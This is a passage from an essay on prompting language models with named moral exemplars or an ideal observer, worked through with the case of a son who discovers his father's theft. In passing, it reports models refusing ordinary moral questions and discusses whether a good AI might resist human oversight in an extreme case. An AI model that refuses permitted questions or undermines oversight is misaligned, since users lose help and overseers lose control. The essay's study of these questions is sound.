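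The model may also decline to answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that an open OpenAI model often refused to allocate rewards by group. When the prompt named the psychological study, refusals rose from 14.4% to 23.8% for groups called Klee and Kandinsky but fell from 19.4% to 10.0% for openly fictional groups formed by a coin flip. A comparison that excludes refusals could make one set of names look fairer than another because the model refused different questions.

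The third test compares a base model with its post-trained versions. A tendency already strong in the base model probably comes from pre-training, while one that appears only later points to post-training. If preference training makes answers more uniform and more universal in tone, it may have selected an institutional consensus. *MillStone* (2025) cites a study by David Rozado in which base models were relatively unbiased on political questionnaires and fine-tuned models leaned left, which fits this last explanation.

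The direction in which post-training shifts a model varies, though. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how far models let personal preferences override cultural norms. Post-training moved Llama clearly, and Qwen slightly, towards allowing the preference, and moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norm. If such differences carry over to moral advice, the same observer description might lead one model to respect a son's wish to report his father and another to stress what his community expects of him.

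A model that gives balanced answers may still have leanings. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that a post-trained model gave several perspectives on all 84 political prompts, but that its internal activity still contained a detectable partisan signal. The paper also argues that forced-choice questionnaires may make a model appear to lean left by ruling out balanced answers. The son needs to choose, and a model that seems balanced when it can discuss both options could still consistently favor one when he asks it to pick.

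### Removing one property at a time

Someone who prefers descriptions can accept most of this and reply that a description at least states its properties explicitly. A prompt writer can delete one word from "informed, impartial and calm" and see whether the advice changes, whereas the name "Luther" has no separate word for his hostility to Jews that she could delete.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simple test of this kind. Two of its prompts ask a model to divide $100 with another player and differ only in whether they call the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. A prompt writer could likewise ask a model the son's question many times each with and without the word "impartial", and count how often the model recommends reporting the father in each case.

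*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several models rate encyclopedia articles for neutrality, using an eight-part definition that included presenting all significant viewpoints fairly and separating facts from opinions. When the researchers deleted the definition, 86.25% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, and 95.8% did not switch between positive and negative.

The models evidently already applied a standard of neutrality close enough to the definition to make most of it redundant. This is useful if the prompt writer shares that standard, but it also means that a careful list of properties can appear to set the standard while having little effect. A definition of an ideal observer might have more or less effect on judgments about a theft, since that task differs from rating articles.

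Such tests are easy to misread because trivial changes to a prompt can also change the answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral answers. If deleting "calm" changes the advice in a few runs, the prompt writer should check whether a trivial rewording changes it just as often. She could also replace "impartial" with "give the employer's interests the same weight as my father's". If this changes the advice more than trivial rewordings do, the model probably took "impartial" to mean something else.

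Deleting words from the list cannot remove the Assistant's defaults, because they are present in every version of the prompt. To look for these defaults, she can compare models or languages, or add a line about something the description left open, such as how much weight to give the son's religious duty to his father.

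## How narrowly each wording fixes the answer

Even after dealing with Luther's prejudices or an observer's default opinions, a prompt writer needs to know how much the advice will vary. If she sends the same prompt ten times, the model might advise the son to keep quiet in seven replies and to report his father in three. One possible cause is that the model interprets the prompt differently from run to run. Another is that it always plays the same character, who is undecided about the case. Clearer wording can remove only the variation that comes from differences in interpretation.

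### Variation within and between characters

The weighted sum over characters given earlier, a *mixture model*, keeps these causes apart if we assume that the prompt affects the answer only by selecting a character. Write w for the weight a character receives, p for the probability that this character approves of reporting the father, and m for the average approval over all the characters. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the variance of the answers is

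Variance = Σ w × p(1 − p) + Σ w × (p − m)²

The left-hand sum is the variance within characters, which is large when each is undecided, and the right-hand sum is the variance between characters, which is large when they disagree. Precision depends on the variance between characters, because precision concerns how much the readings that satisfy the prompt differ from one another.

The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose "Answer as Confucius would" leads a model to answer as the Confucius of the sheep passage 80% of the time and as a generic wise old man 20% of the time. Suppose also that the description of an ideal observer leads it to answer half the time as a judge who counts every loss equally, and half the time as one who thinks impartiality permits some loyalty to family.

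| Prompt | Weights | Approval of reporting | Average approval | Variance between characters | Variance within characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Description | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For the name, the average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The variance between characters is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.04, and the variance within them is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12.

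In this example the name is the more precise wording, but other numbers would reverse the result. Suppose the name gave equal weight to two versions of Confucius, who approve of reporting 10% and 70% of the time, while the description gave 90% of the weight to a judge who approves 90% of the time and 10% to one who approves 60% of the time. The variance between characters would then be 0.09 for the name and about 0.008 for the description. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth just from knowing that one wording is a name and the other a description.

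Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether the answers vary because the model plays one undecided character or several decided ones. The variance of yes-or-no answers is always m(1 − m), where m is the approval rate, so either case could produce 20 approvals of reporting in a hundred runs. A prompt writer can learn more by spelling out each reading she can think of and running it separately. If "the Confucius of the *Analects*" and "a wise old man" produce very different approval rates, the name alone probably allows both readings.

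Accuracy depends on which answer she wanted. If she wanted the son to stay silent, the prompt with the invented name gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the description does so 60% of the time. If she wanted him to report the theft, the name gives the wrong answer 80% of the time and the description 40%, although the name is still more precise.

### What the texts settle about the father

The sources behind a name show where portrayals of that person are likely to differ. Confucius clearly opposes reporting one's father, at least in the sheep passage. Passage 4.18 of the *Analects* adds that a son should object gently when his parents are wrong and remain respectful if they do not listen. It doesn't cover a father who ignores his son and goes on stealing while a colleague comes under suspicion. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a later work that presents him in conversation with a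 student, Confucius rejects the idea that a good son simply obeys, and says that a son must contend with a father who is about to do wrong. A model could thus portray a Confucius who gives up after a gentle word or one who keeps arguing, and either portrayal would have textual support, though the son doesn't go to the authorities in either text.

The Gospels contain no case of a son who discovers his father's theft. In Mark, Jesus lists the commandments against stealing and defrauding alongside the commandment to honour one's parents, without ranking them. In Luke, a man asks him to make his brother share an inheritance, and Jesus declines to judge between them. He gives a more definite procedure in Matthew 18, where he tells his followers to speak privately to a brother who sins, then to bring one or two others, and finally to tell the church. Some early manuscripts have "sins" where others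 have "sins against you". Under the longer wording, the instruction might not cover the son, since the father wronged the company. A model also has to decide whether the instruction to tell the church extends to telling the personnel department. Jesus also praises Zacchaeus, a tax collector who promises to repay fourfold anyone he has cheated, which suggests that the father should return the money.

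Atticus Finch, the lawyer in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* (1960), comes closer to the son's problem than most fictional exemplars. Near the end, Atticus believes that his son Jem has killed a man who attacked him. The sheriff proposes to record that the man fell on his own knife, but Atticus refuses to have the matter hushed up for Jem's sake. He accepts the sheriff's story only after learning that the killer was Boo Radley, a reclusive neighbour who had saved the children. Atticus is thus clear that a father should not hide the truth to shield his own child, but he accepts doing so to protect a vulnerable man from publicity. The novel does not settle whether a son owes the same openness about his father. Atticus also appears in *Go Set a Watchman* (2015), where he is older and opposes desegregation. A model influenced by both versions would answer questions about race far less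 consistently than questions about theft.

Firth's definition keeps ignorance, fear and favouritism out of the verdict but does not determine how to weigh a family's trust against a company's money. Unlike the texts about Confucius and Jesus, it includes no first step, such as a private talk.

A prompt can narrow the answer to one part of the son's question much more than another. Confucius and Jesus would probably both have him speak to his father first. It is much less clear what either would have him do if that fails, which may be the part he most needs answered.

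### How much answers vary under a persona

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how stable a model's moral answers are when it plays a character. They told each of 15 models to role-play 100 people, using written descriptions from a collection made for producing synthetic data. Each character answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times, which took 30,000 requests per model. The characters rated, from 0 to 5, how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong and how much they agreed with moral statements. The questionnaire covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns whose vocabulary Simmons counted.

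They define *moral robustness* as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ratings when the same character answers the same item repeatedly. It is high when a model gives nearly the same rating each time it plays one character. To measure *moral susceptibility*, they average each character's ratings on an item, take the standard deviation of these averages across characters, and then average over the items. This is high when a model's ratings vary widely with the character it plays.

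Robustness is easier to compare with susceptibility after converting it back to points on the rating scale, as in the middle column below.

| Model | Typical spread when repeating one character | Typical spread across characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

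In every model, answers varied more with the character being played than by chance between repeated runs. Even in DeepSeek V3, the least robust model, the spread across characters was more than twice the spread from repetition. Susceptibility differed fairly little between models, from 0.66 to 1.04, but robustness differed by a factor of up to about 33.

The choice of character affected some moral concerns more than others. It moved fairness ratings by less than the overall average in all 15 models and care ratings by less than average in 13, so loyalty, authority and sanctity as a group must have moved more. Costa and colleagues picked out three characters because they caused large shifts. Averaged over the models, these characters' loyalty ratings were 1.63, 3.96 and 4.74, compared with 2.53 when the models played no character. The son's dilemma sets loyalty against fairness, and these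 results suggest that changing the character would mostly change how much loyalty counts.

Costa and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to post-training, because models from the same developer had similar scores. The developer accounted for about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and model size had no clear effect. They attribute susceptibility to pre-training, because susceptibility was similar across developers. Both inferences are plausible but indirect, because they did not test any model before and after post-training. They also conjecture that Claude is robust because its training repeatedly has it consider how different values apply to a case, which might give it a clearer idea of each character. But a model would score just as well if post-training only made it more decisive about every rating, whether or not the rating suited the character.

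The measurements also depend on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. Costa and colleagues used a very low temperature, 0.1. If a model gives two ratings probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, it would choose the likelier one about 98% of the time at 0.1. A low setting can therefore make an ambiguous prompt look precise, because the model nearly always gives the same answer. When the researchers raised the temperature for OpenAI's models, robustness fell quickly, while susceptibility changed much less.

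Someone choosing between "Answer as Confucius" and a description of an ideal observer can use robustness to measure how consistent each prompt's answers are. But robustness cannot show whether answers vary because one character is inconsistent or because the prompt produces different characters, since a repeated description may call up a slightly different person each time. The study does not compare named exemplars with ideal observers, though someone could apply its method to both. A questionnaire about general principles also may not predict advice to a particular son.

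### How far a paraphrase can move an answer

Any such comparison would need a control for trivial rewordings, just as deleting one property from a description does. A replication by Himmelreich, published in March 2026, shows how large the effects of such rewordings can be. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering was more willing to sacrifice the one person than GPT-4o, which does not reason first. Himmelreich's paper, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test on four OpenAI models, all now old, and varied the prompt.

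The original prompt tells the model that it knows the trolley problem, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and requires a yes or no and the number of deaths. One of Himmelreich's variants reverses the order of "Yes" and "No", another describes the dilemma instead of naming it, and a third asks whether it is morally permissible to pull the lever. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers to the trolley problem, from 100 requests per combination.

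| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Dilemma described | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Morally permissible" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-4o declined to answer or gave no clear answer to the original prompt 69% of the time, so someone who had used only that prompt would have concluded that it usually won't endorse pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes these responses to safety refusals triggered by a request for advice, "Should I...?" That can't be the whole explanation, because the variant that describes the dilemma apparently keeps those words and still gets "yes" every time. Naming the problem without describing it seems to matter as well.

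Some of the changes may also be legitimate. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so a model could consistently answer "yes" when asked whether the act is permissible and "no" when asked whether someone should do it. This might explain part of GPT-4o-mini's rise in "yes" answers on the footbridge dilemma, from at most 7% to 92%, when the question was about permissibility. It would not explain o3-mini's rise from 2% to 71% when the prompt described the footbridge dilemma instead of naming it.

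Even the same wording did not always give the same result. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% of the time on March 14, although the model version had not changed. Himmelreich suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters or to other software around the model, but he had not recorded the identifier that might have revealed it.

In the worked example, average approval was 20% for the name and 60% for the description. This gap of 40 percentage points would not be decisive in a real experiment that used one prompt of each kind, because GPT-4o's answers moved by twice as much when the dilemma was described instead of named. To attribute a gap to the choice between a name and a description, researchers would have to show that it is larger than the differences among paraphrases of each.

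Suppose, again with invented numbers, that approval rates for paraphrases of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20 points. Comparing one name prompt with one description prompt then gives a standard error of about 28 points, so differences in phrasing could easily produce a gap of 40. With ten paraphrases of each, the standard error falls to about 9 points, and phrasing alone would be unlikely to produce that gap. The researchers should also alternate the prompts on the same days, in case the system changes, and report refusals separately. Otherwise a name that reduces refusals could appear to make the model more likely to report fathers.

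### Names combined with virtues, other names or texts

A prompt writer can try to narrow a name by adding words to it. In the mixture model, added words increase the weight of characters that fit them and reduce the weight of the others:

new weight ∝ old weight × how well the added words fit the character

The invented Confucius prompt gives a weight of 0.8 to the Confucius of the sheep passage and 0.2 to the generic old man. If the writer adds a phrase that fits this Confucius three times as well as the old man, the weights become about 0.92 and 0.08, and the variance between characters falls from 0.04 to about 0.018. If the phrase instead fits the old man three times as well, the weights become 0.57 and 0.43, and the variance rises to about 0.061. Adding detail can therefore make a prompt less precise when the detail supports a reading that otherwise had little weight. This may still be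 an improvement if the writer intended that reading.

The "What would Jesus do?" prompts in *Emergent Alignment* combine Jesus's name with virtues such as compassion, forgiveness and humility. These virtues make a model less likely to act like the Jesus who overturned the money changers' tables, but they do much less to determine who should receive compassion. The father needs it if he is ashamed and in debt, and so does the colleague who may lose her job.

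*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests models with a similar conflict, in which someone who enforces company policy must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee. One prompt presents leniency as an expression of mercy, another presents dismissal as an expression of steadfastness and integrity, and each asks whether the action is morally correct. Both virtues are genuine, so someone who lists "mercy and integrity" after a name has not told the model which should prevail. It would be better to write that mercy comes first when the wrongdoer is willing to repay the money.

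A prompt can also name several exemplars. "Answer as Confucius and Jesus would" could mean that the model should give only the advice they share, find a compromise, or pick whichever has more to say about the case. If the model looks for common ground, the prompt may fix the answer quite precisely on speaking to the father in private. If it picks one exemplar at random, every disagreement between them adds to the variance. The model may also blend them into someone who resembles neither. When Sturgeon and colleagues mixed facts from the lives of different characters, one of their models seemed to respond mainly to the impression that the speaker belonged to the past. Several sages might similarly become one generic sage, so a prompt writer who wants common ground should ask for it explicitly.

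### Adding a source text

Supplying a text along with the name is a more promising way to narrow the answers the name allows. The closest evidence concerns the names of religious traditions, which raise much the same problem as the names of individuals. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models give believers advice that agrees with their own faith, using 555 scenarios from eight traditions, one of them a secular tradition of Western philosophy.

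Each scenario was a dilemma in the user's own words. One version gave the model no information about the user's faith. Another included one line stating that the user was a practising Muslim, Catholic or other adherent who wanted to live by that faith. A third gave the model a guide of about a page to giving advice within the tradition. After the model's first answer, the user pushed back, for instance by asking it to leave religion out or by citing a false authority. Two models, one of which was also among the five being tested, scored the conversation from −1, for advice that runs against the tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise companion within it would endorse.

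After the pushback, the gap between traditions was 0.55 when the model did not know the user's faith, 0.31 with the one-line statement, and 0.23 with the guide. The gap is a measure of accuracy, since it shows how evenly the models met each tradition's standard. Whether a model kept to its answer under pushback is closer to a measure of precision. With only the name of the faith, models tended to give a faithful first answer and then abandon it under pressure, whereas the guide helped them keep to it.

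In one scenario, the user must make medical decisions for their father, who is dying of cancer in a place where assisted dying is legal. Told that the user was a practising Catholic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rejected assisted dying and recommended palliative care and a priest, which scored +1. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it replied that the father's own choice would carry great weight if certain medical and legal conditions were met. The judging model scored the whole conversation −1, though Terra's reply could reasonably be read as respecting a new request rather than failing to keep to the old one. On either reading, the word "Catholic" did not determine what the model said two messages later.

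Part of the guide's advantage may come from how the researchers scored the answers. The judging models also received the tradition's guide, along with guidance specific to the scenario, so the guided models had seen part of the standard used to mark them. The comparison is still useful, because a source text is meant to state the standard. It shows that models can follow a guide, but not that the guide interprets the faith correctly. Kadous and colleagues also report that a guide loses some of its effect when up to 12,000 tokens of other text separate it from the dilemma. If a son adds Confucius's sayings at the start of a long conversation, their influence may weaken.

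Kadous and colleagues give a rare estimate of how much one name leaves open. They compared the advice of seven Protestant traditions on the same everyday questions, using each tradition's own authoritative texts, and found that the concrete advice was identical on 78% of the questions. So "Answer as a Protestant would" might be precise enough for most ordinary questions, but it covers at least two different answers to the other 22%. Since all seven traditions read the Bible, adding the Bible to the prompt might not settle those cases. Naming the tradition would probably help more.

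Tim Hwang, of the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, has tested how scripture affects a model's own choices. According to Kadous and colleagues, one of his 2026 working papers found that adding scripture to the context raised larger models' scores on VirtueBench but not smaller models'. *JaleesBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark by Kadous and Olsen, describes VirtueBench as a test of what the model itself does when tempted in a moral situation. The title of Hwang's paper refers to psalms, which are mostly prayers and songs and contain few instructions for particular cases. If psalms improve a model's choices, they may do so by changing the kind of character it plays rather than by telling it what to do. In another paper, Hwang had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. He found that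 scripture changed how the models played, provided they had room to deliberate.

A higher score in these results means that a model chose the virtuous option more often. Precision would require evidence that the model gave the same answer across different readings, so the results don't show that scripture makes a name more precise. A prompt writer who wants precision should choose a passage that addresses her question. For example, Matthew 18 would give a model more guidance on whom the son should speak to than psalms would, however many she included.

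### The unnamed good person in Anthropic's constitution

Developers have used the middle wording, an unnamed good person, in documents that guide training. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, a model criticised and revised its own replies according to a list of written principles. One principle for comparing two replies was to prefer the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The words "polite" and "friendly" narrow the manner of the reply but do little to narrow its verdict on a father who steals.

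Anthropic now uses a much longer document to describe the character it wants for Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote that they wanted Claude "to be a good person" and to help people as a good person would. The June 2026 copy keeps the part about helping but omits "to be a good person". Anthropic still wants Claude to be a good, wise and virtuous agent, so the omission does not seem to reflect a lower moral aim. It might reflect reluctance to call Claude a person, but the passage gives no reason.

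Both versions also appeal to a good person when they explain why Claude should not undermine human oversight. Anthropic thinks that not undermining it is "what a good person would do if they were in Claude’s position". Claude's position matters to the argument because current training can leave an AI system with mistaken values that nobody has noticed. A good person who knew that her own values could be mistaken in this way might accept oversight that she would otherwise resent.

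Someone could accept all of this and still think that a good person would resist oversight in an extreme case. Anthropic rules out such resistance with explicit instructions instead of relying on the phrase. It ranks safety above ethics when they conflict, and tells Claude not to undermine oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. The idea of a good person is part of the justification for those instructions.

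For most other questions, Anthropic accepts less precision. It generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, though it acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks rules make more sense when errors would have severe consequences or when someone might exploit the lack of a firm commitment. By that reasoning, a good person's judgment may be enough for the son's private question, but a company that wants a model to handle hundreds of theft reports should probably write rules.

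*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) relies almost entirely on an unnamed virtuous person. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a ten-article constitution with a general direction to be virtuous. They wrote ten versions of this direction and drew one at random each time the model criticised and revised a reply, so that no single phrasing would determine the result. This is a sensible control for the problem Himmelreich found, and people who compare prompts could use it too.

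The ten versions differ slightly in meaning, however. One refers to the most virtuous and wise person the model can *conceive of*, which comes close to an ideal observer. Another refers to the most virtuous person it *knows*, and a third to the person it most admires, as Zagzebski's theory would suggest. A fourth describes a person of perfect virtue who, unlike an omniscient judge, has only the model's own knowledge and constraints. Choosing among the versions at random prevents any one from dominating, but it also mixes several standards, so some of the variation in the answers may come from the wording.

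## Applying each standard to situations it was not made for

A passage such as Matthew 18 can narrow a model's advice only on questions the passage covers. The sheep passage records what Confucius thought of a son who testifies against his father, so a model can retrieve the answer from its training text. Confucius left no opinion on embryo selection, in which parents using IVF choose among genetically tested embryos. He also never considered whether a company should let an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own, read employees' email to look for fraud. A model that answers these questions "as Confucius" has to extrapolate, and the reader may not notice, because the reply can sound as confident as one about the sheep.

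### From the sheep thief to the AI agent

Anyone who trusts the extrapolation is relying on an argument with three premises:

- Confucius had stable principles.
- The texts about him reveal what those principles were.
- The principles apply unchanged to the new case.

Luther's turn against the Jews shows how much an exemplar's views can change. Confucius also changed his mind, on a smaller matter. In the *Analects*, after his student Zai Yu sleeps in the daytime, he says that he used to trust people to do what they said, but now he watches what they do. A defender could plausibly reply that Confucius valued sincerity throughout and had only learned something about people. But this reply keeps his principle constant by making it more abstract, and "value sincerity" is little help in deciding who may read whose email.

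The principle behind a few recorded verdicts is also hard to identify. Confucius may have wanted the son to stay silent because relatives should never hand one another over to the authorities. Huang explains the silence differently, saying that a father listens better to a son who has not exposed him. Under both principles, the son should stay silent about the sheep. But if the company's AI agent discovers the father's thefts, a rule about relatives gives it no reason to keep quiet, while Huang's reasoning might still favour speaking privately with the father first.

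Confucius did not always apply the rules of ritual unchanged. In passage 9.3 of the *Analects*, ritual calls for a linen cap, but people now wear silk, and he goes along with them because silk is more frugal. Ritual also calls for bowing before climbing the steps to the hall. People now bow at the top, but he still bows below because he finds the new practice arrogant. A reader who knew only that Confucius revered ritual would have expected him to reject both changes.

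Confucius also says in the *Analects* that people should not make plans for an office they do not hold. That could be a reason to keep the AI agent out of the email if an agent is like an official, but not if it is more like a ledger. The *Analects* gives no basis for choosing between the two comparisons. With embryo selection, the Confucian concern for continuing the family line might be a reason to choose the healthiest embryo. But a Confucian might also be reluctant to interfere, because the *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that people receive their bodies from their parents and must not harm them. A model could give either answer and sound like Confucius. A prompt writer can at least ask it to name the passage it is relying on and explain how the new case differs.

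A description of an ideal observer does not have to be adapted in this way, since "knows every relevant fact and is impartial" applies to embryos as directly as to sheep. But the model lacks the observer's knowledge. For instance, nobody knows how a society would change if many parents selected embryos for intelligence. Impartiality also does not settle whether an embryo has interests that the observer should count.

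### Doing, advising and approving

The verb in the prompt can change the answer even when the case is familiar. The questions below all ask for Confucius's view of the son and his father.

| Question | What the model has to imagine | How the answer could mislead the son |
|---|---|---|
| "What would Confucius do?" | Confucius in the son's place, with his own character and skills | The plan may need tact that the son lacks. |
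| "What would Confucius advise?" | Confucius talking to the son as he is | The advice may ask too little of a son who underrates himself. |
| "What would Confucius approve of?" | Confucius judging what the son does | He might approve of several courses of action, or of none. |

What an exemplar would do can differ from what he would advise. Confucius gave Zilu and Ran Qiu opposite advice to suit their temperaments, so he can't have been telling both to do what he would have done himself. The difference is larger for Jesus, whom Christians believe could forgive sins and work miracles. A son who asks what Jesus would *do* about the theft might get a plan that depends on authority the son doesn't have.

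Approval differs from both because it can be given after an act, for the motive behind it. Confucius might respect a son's courage in reporting his father but still think the son had made a mistake. A model that grades replies by what Confucius "would approve of" could therefore give a high mark to advice he would never have offered.

### A liar who keeps a list

Rosalind Hursthouse and others proposed that an act is right if and only if a fully virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. The philosopher Robert Johnson raised a well-known objection to this definition in "Virtue and Right" (2003). McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, describes Johnson's example of a habitual liar who writes down her lies to help herself stop. This seems a good thing for her to do, but a fully virtuous person has no lies to write down,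 so the definition implies that keeping the list is not right.

Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018) use this objection in *Virtues for the Imperfect* to argue that the definition is false. The definition implies that for every right act, there are circumstances in which a virtuous person would perform it. But on their view, some acts are right for people with faults although a fully virtuous person would never perform them. Their other examples include Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows he could not resist the Sirens, and a shopper with a sweet tooth who avoids the ice-cream aisle.

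The son could have a similar fault. Suppose he loses his temper whenever he and his father talk about money. A virtuous son would bring up the thefts calmly over dinner, but if this son tried that, they would end up shouting. He would do better to write a letter or bring his aunt along. Asking "What would Jesus do?" is unlikely to produce either suggestion, because Jesus would not need to do either.

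Virtue ethicists have offered several replies. Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes defining right action by the virtuous person's *reasons* instead of her acts. The liar can act for the sake of honesty, as a virtuous person does, even though the two must do different things to be honest. McAleer objects that very different acts can flow from the same broad reason. In the television series *Dexter*, a serial killer who murders criminals wants justice and a safer city, and so does his step-sister, a police detective. A prompt that asked which reasons would guide Confucius would have the same problem, since "care for your father" could lead to a letter, a confrontation or silence.

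Russell (2008), in *That "Ought" Does Not Imply "Right"*, accepts that people with faults ought to do things that no virtuous person would do, but denies that those acts are "right". On this view, virtue ethicists reserve "right" for acts that deserve full approval. Nieswandt and Hlobil answer that the liar's efforts are praiseworthy and that a theory should explain why. For someone writing a prompt, Russell concedes the most important point, since the son wants to know what he ought to do.

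McAleer suggests reversing the definition, so that an act is wrong if a fully vicious person would characteristically do it. A vicious person would make no effort to improve, so making no effort is wrong. Nieswandt and Hlobil doubt that anyone could be fully vicious, because nobody can be both cowardly and rash about the same thing. Even if a fully vicious person could exist, a prompt telling the son not to act like a scoundrel would leave him with too many options.

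Nieswandt and Hlobil's own solution depends on an ambiguity in "what a virtuous person would do". The phrase could mean what someone who is still virtuous would do in the liar's circumstances, but no such person exists. It could also mean what someone who is virtuous now would do if she *became* a habitual liar. They use the second reading, and they think a virtuous person has tendencies that never show, including a tendency to take corrective steps if her character began to worsen. A prompt based on this reading would ask, "What would Confucius do if he had my temper?"

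That question is more natural to ask about Confucius than about Jesus, because many exemplars had to work on their own faults. Confucius says he worries about failing to correct his, and his student Zengzi says that he examines himself every day, which is close to keeping the liar's list. As a boy, Gandhi stole a piece of gold from his brother's armlet and confessed to his father in a letter. Before leaving to study in England, he vowed to his mother that he would avoid wine, women and meat. Johnson's objection is therefore strongest against prompts that invoke a perfectly virtuous person. A named exemplar with known faults may be a better guide to self-control than someone who never needed it.

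### The conditional fallacy and the ideal adviser

Ideal observers face a similar problem. In *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, Shope (1978) described a mistake he found in several areas of philosophy, including some versions of the ideal observer theory. A philosopher commits this fallacy by defining something in terms of what would happen under a certain condition, without noticing that the condition would change the thing being defined.

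In the son's case, the relevant condition is full information. He only suspects where the money came from, so he probably ought to ask his father before he does anything else. A fully informed judge in his place would already know and would have no reason to ask. A model prompted to say what such a judge would do could therefore leave out the most sensible first step. Firth's formula avoids this problem because his observer reacts to what the son does instead of taking his place. The prompt "Answer as an ideal observer would" can mean either reacting to the son's action or acting in his place.

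Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, offered a solution to this problem in a theory of what is good for a person, leaving morality aside. He imagined an ordinary person, A, who gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own situation, and so becomes A+. According to the passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), the standard is what A+ would want the ordinary A to seek if he were back in A's position, not what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ can want A to ask questions whose answers A+ already knows.

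Michael Smith applied the same idea to reasons for action in *Internal Reasons* (1995). *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) retells Smith's best-known example, adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player loses so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walked over, she would hit her opponent. So the rational version would advise her to leave the court and calm down.

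An adviser of this kind has to decide which of the person's traits to work around and which to correct. Tubert starts from Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink from a glass that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. His adviser should disregard his desire to drink from the glass, because it rests on a false belief, but should respect his desire for a gin and tonic. In general, Tubert's adviser takes as given what the person is capable of doing and any desires that do not depend on other desires. If the son wants to keep quiet only because he wrongly believes that his father would go to prison, the adviser would ignore that wish but take the son's love for his father as given.

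Tubert is explaining reasons that depend on a person's own motives, and her rule would be too permissive for moral advice. If the father enjoyed stealing for its own sake, an adviser who respected that desire might help him avoid getting caught. A moral adviser should instead treat the desire as a fact to plan around. Philosophers also disagree about whether people can rationally criticise desires that aren't based on other desires. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith wrote that his earlier book *The Moral Problem* gave a wrong account of such criticism, and he suggested basing a better one on what it is to be an agent.

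Taking a person's limits as given is also risky because the person may overstate them. If the son says that he could never bring himself to confront his father, an adviser who believes him will recommend something easier. A+ would know whether this was true, but a model has only the son's word, and he has a motive to exaggerate. The prompt could ask what he should do if he can manage a difficult conversation and what he should do if he can't.

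### Whether advice rescues both wordings

Asking for advice works more reliably with an ideal observer than with a named exemplar. The observer's description already includes full information, which covers the son's temper and his other faults. Changing "What would he do?" to "What would he tell me to do?" puts that knowledge to use without adding properties to the description. Rosati's and Sobel's doubts about whether one mind could hold so much information still apply. A+ also differs from Firth's observer, because A+ is an improved version of the son and shares his attachments, whereas the observer may not favour the son's father over anyone else. Railton and Smith show how an ideal figure can take account of a person's weaknesses, but not how much an impartial one should defer to his loyalties.

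Asking what a named exemplar would advise, instead of what they would do, helps only if there is evidence of how that person advised others. There is plenty for Confucius and Jesus. The Gospels show Jesus fitting his advice to the person, as when he tells one rich man to sell everything he has but accepts Zacchaeus's promise to give away half. By contrast, Leopold Socha is known for sheltering Jews in the sewers of Lwów, and a model asked for his advice would have to make most of it up. A person who acts well may also give poor advice. For example, someone who has never been tempted to drink may not know how to help an alcoholic.

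Real advice can also undermine the action it recommends, a version of the conditional fallacy that an imaginary adviser avoids. Suppose the father would confess if his son came to him of his own accord, but would be hurt to learn that a chatbot had told his son to come. A+ can wish that the son would go unprompted, but a model that advises him to go has prompted him, no matter whose name it used.

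### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

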